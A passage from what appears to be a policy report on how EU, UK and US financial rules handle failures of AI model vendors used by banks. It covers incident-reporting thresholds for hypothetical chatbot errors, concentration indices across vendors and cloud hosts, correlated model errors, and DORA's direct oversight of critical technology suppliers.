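Once a bank decides that it has had a notification incident, it must tell its main federal regulator as soon as possible and within 36 hours. It can do this by email or telephone, and has to state only that a notification incident has occurred. The agencies generally do not expect to take action against a bank that notifies them by mistake. Notification is therefore much easier than under the EU and UK rules, but a notice may contain nothing about a model.

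Wrong answers do not easily meet the first test. The US agencies adapted their definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal technical standards body. It treats integrity mainly as protection against improper changes to information. If a vendor's update makes the assistant misquote fees, the fee records are unchanged and the system is still available. A bank that wanted to notify could argue that the wrong fee is information the system transmits. The word "degraded" in the second test seems to fit a model that has become less accurate, but that test applies only to failures that meet the first.

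### Whether a model vendor must warn its banks

The US rule also places a duty on suppliers. A bank service provider must alert every affected bank as soon as possible after it determines that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded its covered services for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to do so. The bank then decides whether to notify its regulator. The EU and UK rules discussed so far apply to financial firms, though both place separate duties on suppliers that the authorities designate as critical.

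Covered services are those subject to the Bank Service Company Act, a 1962 law that applies to clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work done for banks. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Long-Awaited Computer Security Incident Notice Rules* gives data processing, internet banking and mobile banking as examples. The agencies wrote the rule a year before ChatGPT appeared, so whether it covers a model vendor depends on how well the vendor's work fits this general wording.

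A vendor that sells the example bank direct access to its model has a fairly weak case for being exempt. Every day it processes messages from the bank's customers and returns text that the bank uses to handle their disputes. This looks like data processing and replaces clerical work. The vendor could argue that it sells a general tool and that only the bank's own application performs a banking task. But the agencies declined to limit the duty to significant or high-risk providers, which suggests they wanted it to apply broadly.

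If the bank buys the model through a cloud host, the host is more likely than the model's vendor to be the service provider. The agencies expect notice however the service is delivered, including through cloud services for which the bank and the supplier share responsibility. A vendor that only licenses its model to the host, and never receives the customers' messages, is probably not performing a service for the bank. The host would have to tell the bank about the vendor's failure, which it can do only if it knows what happened.

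If the bank runs an open-weight model itself, the developer provides no service, so nobody outside the bank has a duty to warn it.

Even a covered vendor would often have nothing to report. In Wu's outage registry, disruptions averaged 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 hours at OpenAI, so many would end before the four-hour threshold. The FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) notes that scheduled maintenance is exempt, and the full rule also exempts testing and software updates that the vendor has announced to its customers. An announced model update that makes the assistant less accurate might therefore be exempt, unless its effects go beyond what the vendor told the bank to expect.

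The agencies generally will not blame a bank if its supplier fails to notify it. The bank still needs the information, so it should name a contact for these alerts and negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to report shorter outages and changes in the model's behaviour.

### Other US reports

New York's financial regulator separately requires the firms it licenses to report a cybersecurity event within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The rule focuses on acts or attempts to access, disrupt or misuse systems, so it is more likely to cover an attack on the assistant than a poor update.

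Lenders and other financial companies that are not banks may have to report to the Federal Trade Commission instead. This duty began on 13 May 2024, according to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2024). It applies when someone obtains unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers without authorisation, so the leak of 300 customers' data in event C would be too small to trigger it.

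In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns "unauthorized" occurrences, so it does not obviously cover an assistant that simply gives bad answers, even if the errors are expensive. Banking trade groups petitioned the Commission in May 2025 to withdraw the requirement.

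A 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure, known as CIRCIA, will require many financial firms to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties apply only once a final rule takes effect. The federal cybersecurity agency proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target date for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

### The five events in three jurisdictions

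This comparison assumes that the UK and US subsidiaries each have 2 million customers and have the same five events as the EU bank. The UK column is based on the rules that start in March 2027, and the US column covers only the 36-hour rule.

| Event | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: model unavailable for 3 hours | Report | Doubtful | Probably no notice |
| B: wrong fees quoted for nine days | Report, if it is an incident | Probably no incident report | No notice |
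| C: 300 customers' data disclosed | Report | Probably report | No notice |
| D: 1,400 wrong refunds | Very probably report | Probably no incident report | No notice |
| E: ten days' notice of withdrawal | No report | No incident report | No notice |
| E, if the assistant then shuts down for 46 days | Report | Very probably report | Possible notice |

The outage in Event A exceeds DORA's numerical limits for clients and downtime, so the EU bank has almost no choice but to report it. The UK subsidiary has to judge whether customers suffered intolerable harm. A three-hour delay in disputing an old charge seldom causes that, and it is only an eighth of the one-day limit in the subsidiary's impact tolerance. The answer would change if a customer could not stop a fraud that was still taking money from her account.

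The FCA gives some figures for payment firms, but only in case studies. In one, a firm reports a supplier's failure that leaves more than 50,000 users unable to receive income payments. Event A affects 260,000 customers, but they can still receive wages and pay bills, so the case study gives less reason to report it than a comparison of customer numbers alone would. In the US, losing one channel for disputes for three hours is unlikely to be a material disruption when telephones and accounts still work.

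Events B and D fall below the UK and US reporting thresholds, though DORA covers them. Customers who expected a €2 fee and paid €12 can get the difference back, and €180,000 in wrong refunds does not threaten a bank of this size. The UK subsidiary should still consider an ordinary notice under Principle 11, because the FCA would reasonably expect to know that an assistant misled 12,000 people for nine days.

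Event C is the most likely of the original five to need a UK incident report. The PRA expects a report when an incident could compromise a firm's ability to safeguard customers' data. On its own, this test would cover almost any leak, but the PRA describes the factors in its guidance as examples and lets firms use their own measures. The case for reporting is stronger for a leak of addresses and account numbers than for a leak of first names. The subsidiary must separately consider whether to report to the UK's data protection authority.

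In the US, event C clearly harms confidentiality, but it does not materially disrupt the bank, so the 36-hour rule does not apply. Older guidance on unauthorised access to customer information probably does apply, and it calls for the bank to tell its regulator as soon as possible, despite the "no notice" in the table.

The vendor's notice in event E does not itself disrupt anything, so none of the three rules applies on the day it arrives. If the service then shut down for 46 days, with 1,100 customers a day unable to report a charge, about 50,600 would be waiting or turned away by the end. The UK exception for a "temporary, controlled interruption" hardly fits an outage of more than six weeks, and because the UK rule does not include the word "unplanned", the bank would have little basis for arguing that a planned shutdown falls outside it. In the US, 50,600 people are 2.5% of the customer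 base, which may or may not be a "material portion".

The UK and US differ partly because the UK definition starts with the effect on people outside the firm, while the US definition starts with harm to an information system. Suppose an update makes the assistant reject every valid claim for two days. The bank's systems are running normally, but its service has failed because customers cannot get the refunds they are owed. If many of them urgently need the money, the UK subsidiary should report. The US subsidiary could fail just as many customers and still argue that no information system was harmed.

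Malware on the bank's internal network has the opposite result. The US agencies list malware that poses an imminent threat to core business lines as a notification incident, even if customers have noticed nothing. Under the UK definition, it is a near miss until it disrupts a service or affects outside users' data. The EU definition requires both a compromise of security and harm to data or services, so its treatment of wrong answers is closer to the US approach. Its low numerical thresholds bring in many incidents that the UK and US definitions leave out.

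An international bank can share the facts about a failure across the group but has to assess them separately under each set of rules, as it does when classifying the system. The FCA also requires a separate report from each affected firm in a group, even when the failures have the same root cause.

### Failures that no regime would capture

The largest gap in the reporting rules is for errors that occur at a steady rate. Each of the assistant's 48 or so daily mistakes is too small to report, and if the rate never changes, the bank has no event under which to report the total.

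Near misses also go unreported. Suppose the example bank tests a vendor's new model and finds that it wrongly refuses twice as many claims as the old one. The bank keeps the old version, so its customers suffer no harm and it has nothing to report. Other banks may release the new model without running that test.

The same fault can also affect many firms, harming a small number of people at each but many in total. If 50 banks each wrongly refuse 1,500 customers after the same update, 75,000 people are affected. A bank that operates in one country, receives few complaints and loses little money could reasonably conclude that it need not report its share under any of the three systems. The EU and UK definitions let a firm link its own events, but it cannot add up other firms' failures.

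Some failures remain unknown even to the bank. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has no claim, she may believe it and give up without complaining. The bank cannot report an error that nobody has found, so finding these cases depends on the bank checking a sample of refusals.

Supervisors seldom hear about errors in internal tools either. If a model gives credit analysts poor summaries of company accounts, no outside user has lost a service and no system has failed. A loan based on those summaries may go bad a year later, when few people would connect the loss to them.

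### A reporting category for AI failures

Supervisors could close part of this gap by giving AI failures their own category. There has been little public debate about this in finance, so most positions come from arguments about related rules.

The main argument for an AI category in incident reports is that supervisors need to count AI failures to manage them. The FCA knows that more than 40% of the cyber incidents reported to it in 2025 involved a third party. A field for AI would allow a similar count, and might show that dozens of firms had trouble with the same model in the same week. Supervisors have reason to want such data, as *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators are stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

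The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that the UK needs a system for reporting AI incidents across the economy. BaFin's guide makes a more modest recommendation, that firms label AI incidents in their own records. In the US, state attorneys general have pressed Congress for tougher treatment of AI in finance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts them with the federal agencies, which left agentic AI out of their guidance that year. The attorneys general are likely to support a new reporting category for AI incidents, but their argument is about AI rules in general.

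The argument against treating AI failures separately is that the present rules are based on an incident's consequences. A customer who cannot get a refund suffers the same harm whether a language model or a faulty database caused the problem. The US agencies included incidents from every cause for this reason, and the OCC instructs examiners in its framework not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

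Banks would also object to the work of reporting. UK Finance (2025), which represents about 300 firms, stressed clarity and proportionality in its response to the UK proposals. Other respondents warned that asking about root causes early would make firms speculate. The FCA accepted much of this. It let firms wait until they close a report to give the cause, and cut the number of questions on the longer form by about a fifth.

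An AI incident category would also be hard to define. If an assistant gives a wrong answer because it read yesterday's records, one bank might call this an AI failure and another a data failure. As firms add models to more of their software, AI will be involved in more incidents, so the category will be less useful for telling them apart.

These objections are strong against a separate reporting regime but weaker against one extra field that a firm fills in at the end of an investigation. The field would add little work, and it should name the model and its version, since "AI" alone would soon mean very little. But it would apply only to incidents that firms already report, so it would leave out almost all the failures described above.

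Regular statistics would reveal the steady errors better. Each quarter, the example bank could report how many disputes the assistant handled, how many of its decisions the bank checked and how many of those were wrong. At 1,600 disputes a day and an error rate of 3%, the assistant would handle 144,000 disputes in a 90-day quarter and make about 4,320 errors. A supervisor could compare the error rate with earlier quarters and with other banks using the same model. The comparison would be fair only if firms agreed on what counts as an error. A bank that checked its assistant more carefully might also look worse than one that barely checked.

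US agencies can collect some information without imposing new rules, as with their planned request for information on banks' use of AI (The Daily Record, 2026). They could use that request to ask about failures. The OCC has also sought views on a public database of banks' experiences with service providers, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). If the database included model vendors, a bank could learn from it about problems others had with an update, but banks might hesitate to criticise a supplier they still need.

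### What the common format records

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE gives authorities a shared set of fields, so a bank operating in several countries can describe an incident in the same terms in each one. Each authority still decides which incidents firms must report.

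Many of the fields and options in the UK form come from FIRE. The table shows how the UK subsidiary might use the form for event B if it decided to report.

| Field on the UK form | Likely entry for event B | What the entry misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Disruption; the only alternative is data loss | The assistant was online throughout |
| Type of service disruption | Integrity loss, through manipulation, corruption or destruction | The fee data were correct, and only the answers were wrong |
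| Origin | Third party | Whether the bank's own tests should have caught the error |
| Name of the third party | The cloud host | The model's vendor |
| Users affected | 12,000 | How many acted on the wrong fee |
| Description | Free text | Nothing, if the bank includes the model, version and error rate |

The format would work much better for event A. It has fields for when the outage began and ended, how it was discovered, which services and users it affected, how severe it was and what the firm learned. Authorities could combine these reports and see that several banks lost service from the same supplier at the same time.

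The reports might still identify the wrong supplier. On the UK form, a bank names the third party "with which it has an arrangement", and the example bank's arrangement is with the host. If two banks use the same model through different hosts, they will name different companies. A supervisor would discover the common vendor only from the free-text descriptions, or by matching the reports with registers of each bank's supply chain.

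## Measuring dependence on a few model vendors

When a model vendor fails, supervisors need to know within hours which firms have lost a service, which is possible only if they already know who uses the vendor. Concentration risk arises when one firm, or many firms at once, depend on the same few suppliers. DORA requires each firm to assess its own concentration, but a firm can't see how many of its competitors use the same model.

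### What a firm must assess under Article 29

Article 29 of DORA requires a firm to assess two risks before it signs a technology contract that supports a critical or important function. The contract might tie the firm to a supplier that is "not easily substitutable", or it might leave the firm with several such contracts with one supplier or with closely connected suppliers. The firm must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers.

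If the supplier may subcontract the service, the firm must also weigh the benefits and risks of subcontracting, especially when the subcontractor is outside the EU. It must judge whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it or its supervisor from monitoring the work. It must also consider which insolvency law would apply if the supplier went bankrupt, and how quickly the firm could recover its data.

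Article 29 of DORA sets no limit on concentration. The regulation's introduction explains that rigid caps could hinder business and restrict firms' freedom to choose their contracts. A bank may therefore run all its critical services on one vendor's model if it has assessed the risk and can justify the choice.

This assessment is easy to get wrong for language models because contracts with different companies can depend on the same model. Suppose the example bank also buys fraud-screening software that uses the same vendor's model as its assistant. The bank's contracts are with the host and the software company, so comparing the names on them would reveal no overlap. If the vendor withdrew the model, the bank would lose dispute handling and fraud screening together, and the fallback plans for both might rely on the same spare staff. The bank can find this overlap by listing its critical services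 under each model as well as under each contract.

### What supervisors need to see

A supervisor needs to know which model and host each critical service uses, how many customers rely on it, how long a replacement would take, and what the firm's fallback is. If 20 banks use one vendor and all name the same second vendor as their fallback, each bank's plan may pass when tested alone. But if the first vendor fails, the second would receive traffic from all 20 banks at once, and only the supervisor has enough information to predict this.

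In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and that differing definitions made their results hard to compare. To measure third-party dependence, it proposed indicators of how critical an AI service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them.

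The example bank could supply two of these indicators. The assistant receives 80% of the bank's disputes, and testing a replacement model takes eight weeks. The bank can't calculate the concentration indicator because that requires data from other firms.

EU supervisors can use the registers of information. The UK will start collecting registers of material suppliers in March 2027. US banks must notify their federal regulator within 30 days of arranging services covered by the Bank Service Company Act, but that notice does not identify the supplier's own suppliers and might not cover model vendors.

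### The published figures

The most quoted measurement comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which asks firms to name the outside companies behind their AI. In 2024 the top three model providers made up 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022, according to Rodríguez Fernández, who cites the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden. The Bank of England reported that in the same 2024 survey, the top-three share was 73% for cloud providers and 33% for data providers. 凤凰网 gives a 2026 figure of 79% for cloud and computing power together, but none for models.

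The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* uses a different measure, the share of firms that use each vendor.

| Survey | Respondents | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2022 | 71 UK firms | Top three's share of model providers named | 18% |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 118 UK firms | Top three's share of model providers named | 44% |
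| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 196 UK firms, 105 of them in full | Top three's share of cloud and computing relationships | 79% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | Financial firms worldwide | Firms using each vendor's models | OpenAI 76%, Google 57%, Anthropic 35%, DeepSeek 15% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | Financial firms worldwide | Firms that the top three cloud providers serve | Over 80% |

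The rise from 18% to 44% is hard to interpret, partly because the two surveys' samples differ. The 2022 survey also came out shortly before ChatGPT, when firms bought most outside models from specialists in tasks such as fraud scoring. Part of the increase probably reflects the arrival of language model products, which few companies make.

For language models alone, the top three's share is probably well above 44%. The Cambridge percentages imply that 100 firms would name OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 168 times in total. If that were only 44% of all vendor mentions, the same firms would have to name other vendors about 214 times. That is implausible for language models, but plausible for the UK survey, which covers every kind of AI model. The comparison is rough because the surveys cover different countries and years.

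None of these percentages measures how much a firm relies on a vendor. A bank that uses a model only to draft emails counts the same as one that uses it to handle disputes. The 2026 UK survey has some evidence on how important the systems are. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the number of highly material AI systems rose from 2024, although they fell from 16% to about 7% of all systems. Outside suppliers' share of these highly material systems rose from 35% to 53%, so the number they supply must have grown by more than half.

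Ten firms reported 43% of the systems in that survey, so figures based on system counts depend heavily on those firms' choices. Wraight reports that 40% of respondents rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to do so over the next one to three years.

In November 2026, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" adds to operational risk. The ECB also found that month, according to EconoTimes, that a few large companies outside the EU supply much of the technology that banks outsource. That finding covers all outsourced technology and does not measure any model vendor's share.

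More evidence may come from the AI Consortium, a forum of firms and officials that the Bank of England and the FCA launched in May 2025. It planned to publish a report later in 2026 on risks including concentration among model providers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

### Dependence that the figures miss

A survey can count only the suppliers that firms name. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may answer "Amazon", and one that buys a ready-made assistant for handling disputes may name only the software company that sells it. Many firms could not give a fuller answer, since most lack deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy.

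The companies that sell AI to financial firms themselves rely on the same few suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 33% of these companies use Anthropic's models and 55% use Amazon's cloud. If a bank buys products from three of them, all three may depend on the same model. Regulators share some of this dependence, since 48% of those surveyed use OpenAI's models. An OpenAI outage could therefore leave a regulator without some of its tools while it tries to find out which firms have lost a service.

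The EU registers should be better than surveys because they record supply chains and identify companies by official codes. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks across the EU financial system, expects the registers to make third-party risk easier to manage, but warns that they might not fully capture dependencies further down the chain (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026). It also notes that some firms are exempt from keeping a register, so the registers can't give a complete view of the sector.

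The ECB has said that mapping technology supply chains could reveal common exposures and single points of failure. Both authorities describe what the registers should make possible, but neither says how many firms depend on each model vendor.

To measure dependence on model vendors, a supervisor would have to search the registers for known vendors by company name, since the registers have no category for AI models. This would work fairly well for Anthropic, which sells little besides AI, but poorly for Google or Microsoft, because a bank that rents storage from Google can look the same in the registers as one that rents a language model.

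Data quality is another obstacle. In a 2024 trial, 1,039 firms sent registers to the European Supervisory Authorities, and only 6.5% passed every check. Half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so the errors in many registers were probably easy to fix. But a register can pass every check and still leave out the model vendor, because an automatic check can't detect a supplier that the firm never entered.

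### Ten banks, six software suppliers, two vendors and one host

A hypothetical sector shows how much measured dependence varies with the type of supplier a supervisor counts. Ten banks of equal size each buy a dispute assistant from one of six software companies. Three of those companies serve six of the banks and use vendor X's model. The other three serve the remaining four banks and use vendor Y's model. Both models run on the same host.

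The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a common measure of concentration. A supervisor calculates it by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. It reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

| Layer | Banks using each company | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies | Banks that the largest company's failure stops |
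|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Model vendor | 6, 4 | 5,200 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Host | 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |

A single failure at the host would stop all ten banks, but a supervisor that saw only the direct suppliers would conclude that the sector relied on the equivalent of five companies and that no single failure could stop more than three.

A top-three share, which the UK survey uses, would hide part of the difference. The three largest software companies serve 70% of the banks. The top-three share is 100% for both the vendors and the host, even though an outage at vendor X leaves four banks working and an outage at the host leaves none.

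Poor records would lower the index. If the three software companies that use vendor X each gave a different name for it, the supervisor would see four vendors serving three, two, one and four banks, and the index would be 3,000 instead of 5,200. The register has a field for a supplier's ultimate parent company, which would correct this error if firms filled it in consistently.

Counting every bank equally can also single out the wrong vendor. If one of vendor Y's four banks had 11 million customers and the other nine banks had 1 million each, Y's model would serve 70% of customers but only 40% of banks. Weighted by customers, the index for vendors would be 5,800, and Y would be the more important vendor to watch.

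The index also ignores fallbacks. If four of vendor X's six banks kept Y's model ready as a live backup, an outage at X would stop only two banks, but the index for main vendors would still be 5,200. A supervisor should therefore also estimate, for each company, how many banks would lose a critical service if it failed and whether the remaining companies could carry the extra load. In this case, Y would suddenly serve eight banks instead of four.

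### Shared outages and shared errors

Firms that depend on the same supplier can all lose a service at once or all act on the same mistake. The risk of a shared outage depends on every layer beneath the service, while the risk of a shared error depends mostly on the model. Moving five of the ten banks to a second host would halve the host index to 5,000, but the banks that use vendor X would still repeat its errors.

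There is strong evidence that a single technology failure can disrupt many firms at once. The failure at Amazon in October 2025 affected customers of several UK banks on the same morning. The ESRB cites the faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024 as the largest operational incident in history, with estimated costs above $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone. But EconoTimes reports that the ECB says no cyber incident has yet become systemic in euro-area banking. Language model vendors have also had documented outages, sometimes on the same day, but the records don't establish how many critical financial services stopped as a result.

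A shared error is harder to detect because every service appears to work. Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender's model wrongly rejects 3% of them. If the errors are independent, about three people are rejected by all three lenders. If the lenders use one model that makes identical mistakes, that number rises to 3,000. Real results would fall between these figures because lenders give their models different data and instructions.

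Using different vendors reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used public tests and a résumé-screening task, so the correlation in banks' own work could be higher or lower.

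There is less evidence from financial markets. Rodríguez Fernández cites an International Monetary Fund finding that AI-driven exchange-traded funds traded their holdings more often than other funds, with a spike in March 2020, when markets fell sharply. This fits the idea that AI makes funds react together. But that episode predates today's language models, and the funds could have reacted to the same news for reasons unrelated to AI.

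凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other's trades. This danger comes from programs interacting and could arise even if every firm used a different model, so the simulation does not show what happens when many firms rely on the same one.

According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*, the ECB says trouble can spread through an outage or through similar investment decisions. The ECB recommends that firms map their AI and cloud dependencies, plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, and monitor their models more closely. Using a second region helps only against outages. To find shared errors, supervisors could give several banks the same invented disputes and compare which ones their assistants get wrong.

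### Vendors outside the EU

The ESRB points out that all but one of the leading AI providers used by the financial sector have their headquarters outside the EU, mainly in the United States and China. The exception is Mistral, in France. A vendor has to follow its own government's orders, so several European banks could lose access at the same time even if their vendors competed with each other and used separate data centres.

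The ESRB's main example is access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI first offered these mostly to American institutions. They later included some EU institutions, though not in every member state, before Anthropic withdrew access under the US order of June 2026. The ESRB considers the restrictions limited but thinks governments could plausibly extend them, as they have with advanced chips. The episode is evidence that a government can cut off access to a model, but weaker evidence that it would cut off an ordinary assistant, because few banks need models with advanced cyber abilities to answer customers.

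In the ten-bank example, if vendors X and Y were both American, the index would be 10,000 when calculated by country, compared with 5,200 by vendor. Moving every bank to Mistral would remove the dependence on the US but raise the vendor index to 10,000. Moving only Y's four banks to Mistral would lower the country index to 5,200 and leave the vendor index unchanged.

Article 29 deals with some of these risks. Before signing with a supplier established outside the EU, a firm must consider whether it can comply with EU data protection rules and whether the law in that country is effectively enforced. But Anthropic and OpenAI both contract with EU customers through Irish companies, so on a literal reading the suppliers are in the EU and the extra checks do not apply. A bank that relied on this reading would miss the most important risk, which is that an American export order would bind the American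 company that controls the model.

### Reasons to worry less

Competition among vendors makes any one company less likely to stay dominant. In the Cambridge survey, the shares of firms using OpenAI and Google add up to 133%, so at least 33% must use both. According to Wraight, the British technology trade body techUK argues that financial firms can control technology without owning it if they have a choice of suppliers. Similarly, the law firm CMS reports that a UK government plan of July 2026 responds to the sector's dependence on a few cloud and AI providers by calling for a more diverse supply and more domestic capability.

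A firm that uses two vendors may still rely on each for a different task. If it uses OpenAI's model for writing software and Google's for answering customers, it has two dependencies and no fallback for either. If most firms switch to whichever model is currently best, competition can also move the concentration from one vendor to another instead of reducing it.

Making it cheaper to switch vendors would help more. The example bank spends €200,000 a year on two engineers to keep a second vendor live. If better tools reduced that to half an engineer, or €50,000, many smaller banks could afford the same protection. Vendor capacity would still be a limit when many firms switch at once. In the ten-bank sector, if all six of vendor X's banks moved to Y during an outage, Y's load would rise to two and a half times normal.

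Open-weight models remove the dependence on a vendor's service. ECB researchers associate AI's efficiency gains particularly with smaller, more specific models, according to Central Banking's *ECB warns against AI market concentration in financial services*. These models are also the easiest for a bank to run. But banks that download the same model still share its errors, and those that run it on the same cloud are exposed to the same outages. A bank would also still depend on the developer for future versions.

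Large vendors' systems may also be more reliable than the ones they replace. According to EconoTimes, the ECB acknowledges that big technology providers may have privileged access to frontier models and the expertise to use them to protect their customers. A small bank would struggle to match that access and expertise.

This argument is strongest when each bank considers only its own service. Suppose ten banks run separate systems that fail independently and are each down 1% of the time. If they all move to a shared vendor that is down only 0.5% of the time, each bank's yearly downtime falls from 88 hours to 44. But all ten banks would then be down together for those 44 hours, whereas five or more of the separate systems would be down together for less than one second a year. Each bank has made a sensible choice, but customers who find their bank's assistant unavailable can no longer turn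 to another of these banks.

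## Bringing model vendors under direct supervision

A bank can prepare to lose access to a model, but it cannot stop other banks from losing access to the same model on the same day, and its supervisor usually has no power over the vendor. The EU and the UK therefore let financial authorities oversee a small number of technology suppliers directly. DORA calls such a supplier a critical ICT third-party provider (CTPP), and UK law calls it a critical third party (CTP). The US has no comparable list of critical suppliers, although since 1962 its bank examiners have been able to inspect work that outside companies do for banks.

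### How the EU designates a supplier

To decide which technology suppliers are critical, the three European Supervisory Authorities start with the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then apply the tests in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024). A supplier must pass every first-stage test, and only services that support critical or important functions count.

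| Subject | First-stage test |
|---|---|
| Number and size of customers | At least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers, use the supplier, and they hold at least 10% of that category's assets |
| Systemically important banks | One global bank, three other important banks, or one of those others with an especially high importance score |
| Other systemically important firms | One clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds |
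| Difficulty of replacement | For at least 10% of the firms in one category, no other supplier has the capacity, or moving would be highly difficult |

Read literally, the rules require a vendor to pass both tests on systemically important firms. A vendor that served every large bank in Europe would fail if it had no systemically important customers outside banking.

In the second stage, the authorities use their judgement to assess how badly a failure would disrupt the customers, how far those customers depend on each other, whether suppliers share the same subcontractors and whether any real alternative exists.

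The supplier then has six weeks to respond to the assessment. If the authorities designate it as critical, oversight starts within a month of their notice, and the supplier has to tell its financial customers about the designation. The authority whose sector holds the largest share of those customers' assets becomes the Lead Overseer. For a vendor that mainly serves banks, that would be the European Banking Authority.

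The authorities may base the assessment on data they received by 31 December of the previous year, so a decision in November could rely on contracts that firms recorded almost a year earlier. In that time, a bank can move its assistant to another vendor or let it pay refunds.

A supplier that is not on the list can apply to join it, but must still meet the criteria. The authorities have six months to decide. The technical standard on applications, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, requires applicants to give enough detail to assess whether they are critical, and requires the authorities to reject incomplete applications. A model vendor's application could be useful because the vendor knows of customers that are missing from the registers. But the vendor may not know which customers use its model for critical work, or who buys it through a cloud host.

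DORA exempts some suppliers from designation as CTPPs, including companies that serve only their own group and financial firms that provide technology to other financial firms. The example bank's EU parent therefore could not become a CTPP by running the assistant for other firms in the group.

### What an EU overseer can require

The Lead Overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations. The EU regulation lets it examine a supplier's security, availability and capacity, the "quality" of its services, how promptly it reports incidents to customers, and how easily those customers can leave. It could therefore ask a model vendor how it tests new versions, even if a bad version would not count as an incident at the banks using it.

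Recommendations can also cover contract terms that affect the risk of a single point of failure. The example bank wants at least twelve weeks' notice before its vendor retires a model, but is too small to insist on it. An overseer could recommend that the vendor give twelve weeks' notice to every financial customer in the EU, which no bank could achieve by negotiating alone.

The vendor has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain its refusal. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer discloses that publicly. This process is slow for language models. If an inspection ended on 1 March, the overseer would have until 1 June to make recommendations, and the vendor could reply as late as 31 July, five months after the inspection. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 preview through its API for less time than that.

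Fines apply only when a supplier withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report on what it has done about the recommendations. They can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €10 billion would pay at most about €274,000 a day, or €50 million over six months. That is enough to make most companies hand over documents, but a supplier that cooperates fully can reject every recommendation without being fined.

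The strongest measure applies to the supplier's customers. National authorities must tell financial firms about the risks the overseer has identified, and the firms must take them into account. If a firm does not, its authority can warn it that an order may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the authority can then order the firm to suspend or end its use of the supplier. The example bank needs eight weeks, or 56 days, to test a replacement model, so an order could arrive before it had finished. The authority must allow time for an orderly exit, but if many banks had to leave one vendor at the same time, they could cause the shortage of capacity that supervisors fear.

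Oversight is also weaker outside the EU. The overseer must first work through the supplier's EU subsidiary and premises. It can inspect a site outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. Otherwise it must rely on the documents it has and take the missing inspection into account in its recommendations.

A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within twelve months, or financial firms can no longer use it. Anthropic and OpenAI already contract with EU customers through Irish companies, so they could probably meet this condition easily. But those Irish companies might be unable to explain how their American parents train models, or to decide when a model is retired.

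### The EU list and the Paris statement

On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list.

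Specialist AI developers may be added to the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said these companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the authorities' joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. The officials set no timetable and announced no designation. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) similarly says that DORA "could eventually" reach these companies.

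DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year, but the 2025 list of 19 names was still current the day after the conference. If a vendor had applied that day, the authorities would have had until early June 2027 to decide.

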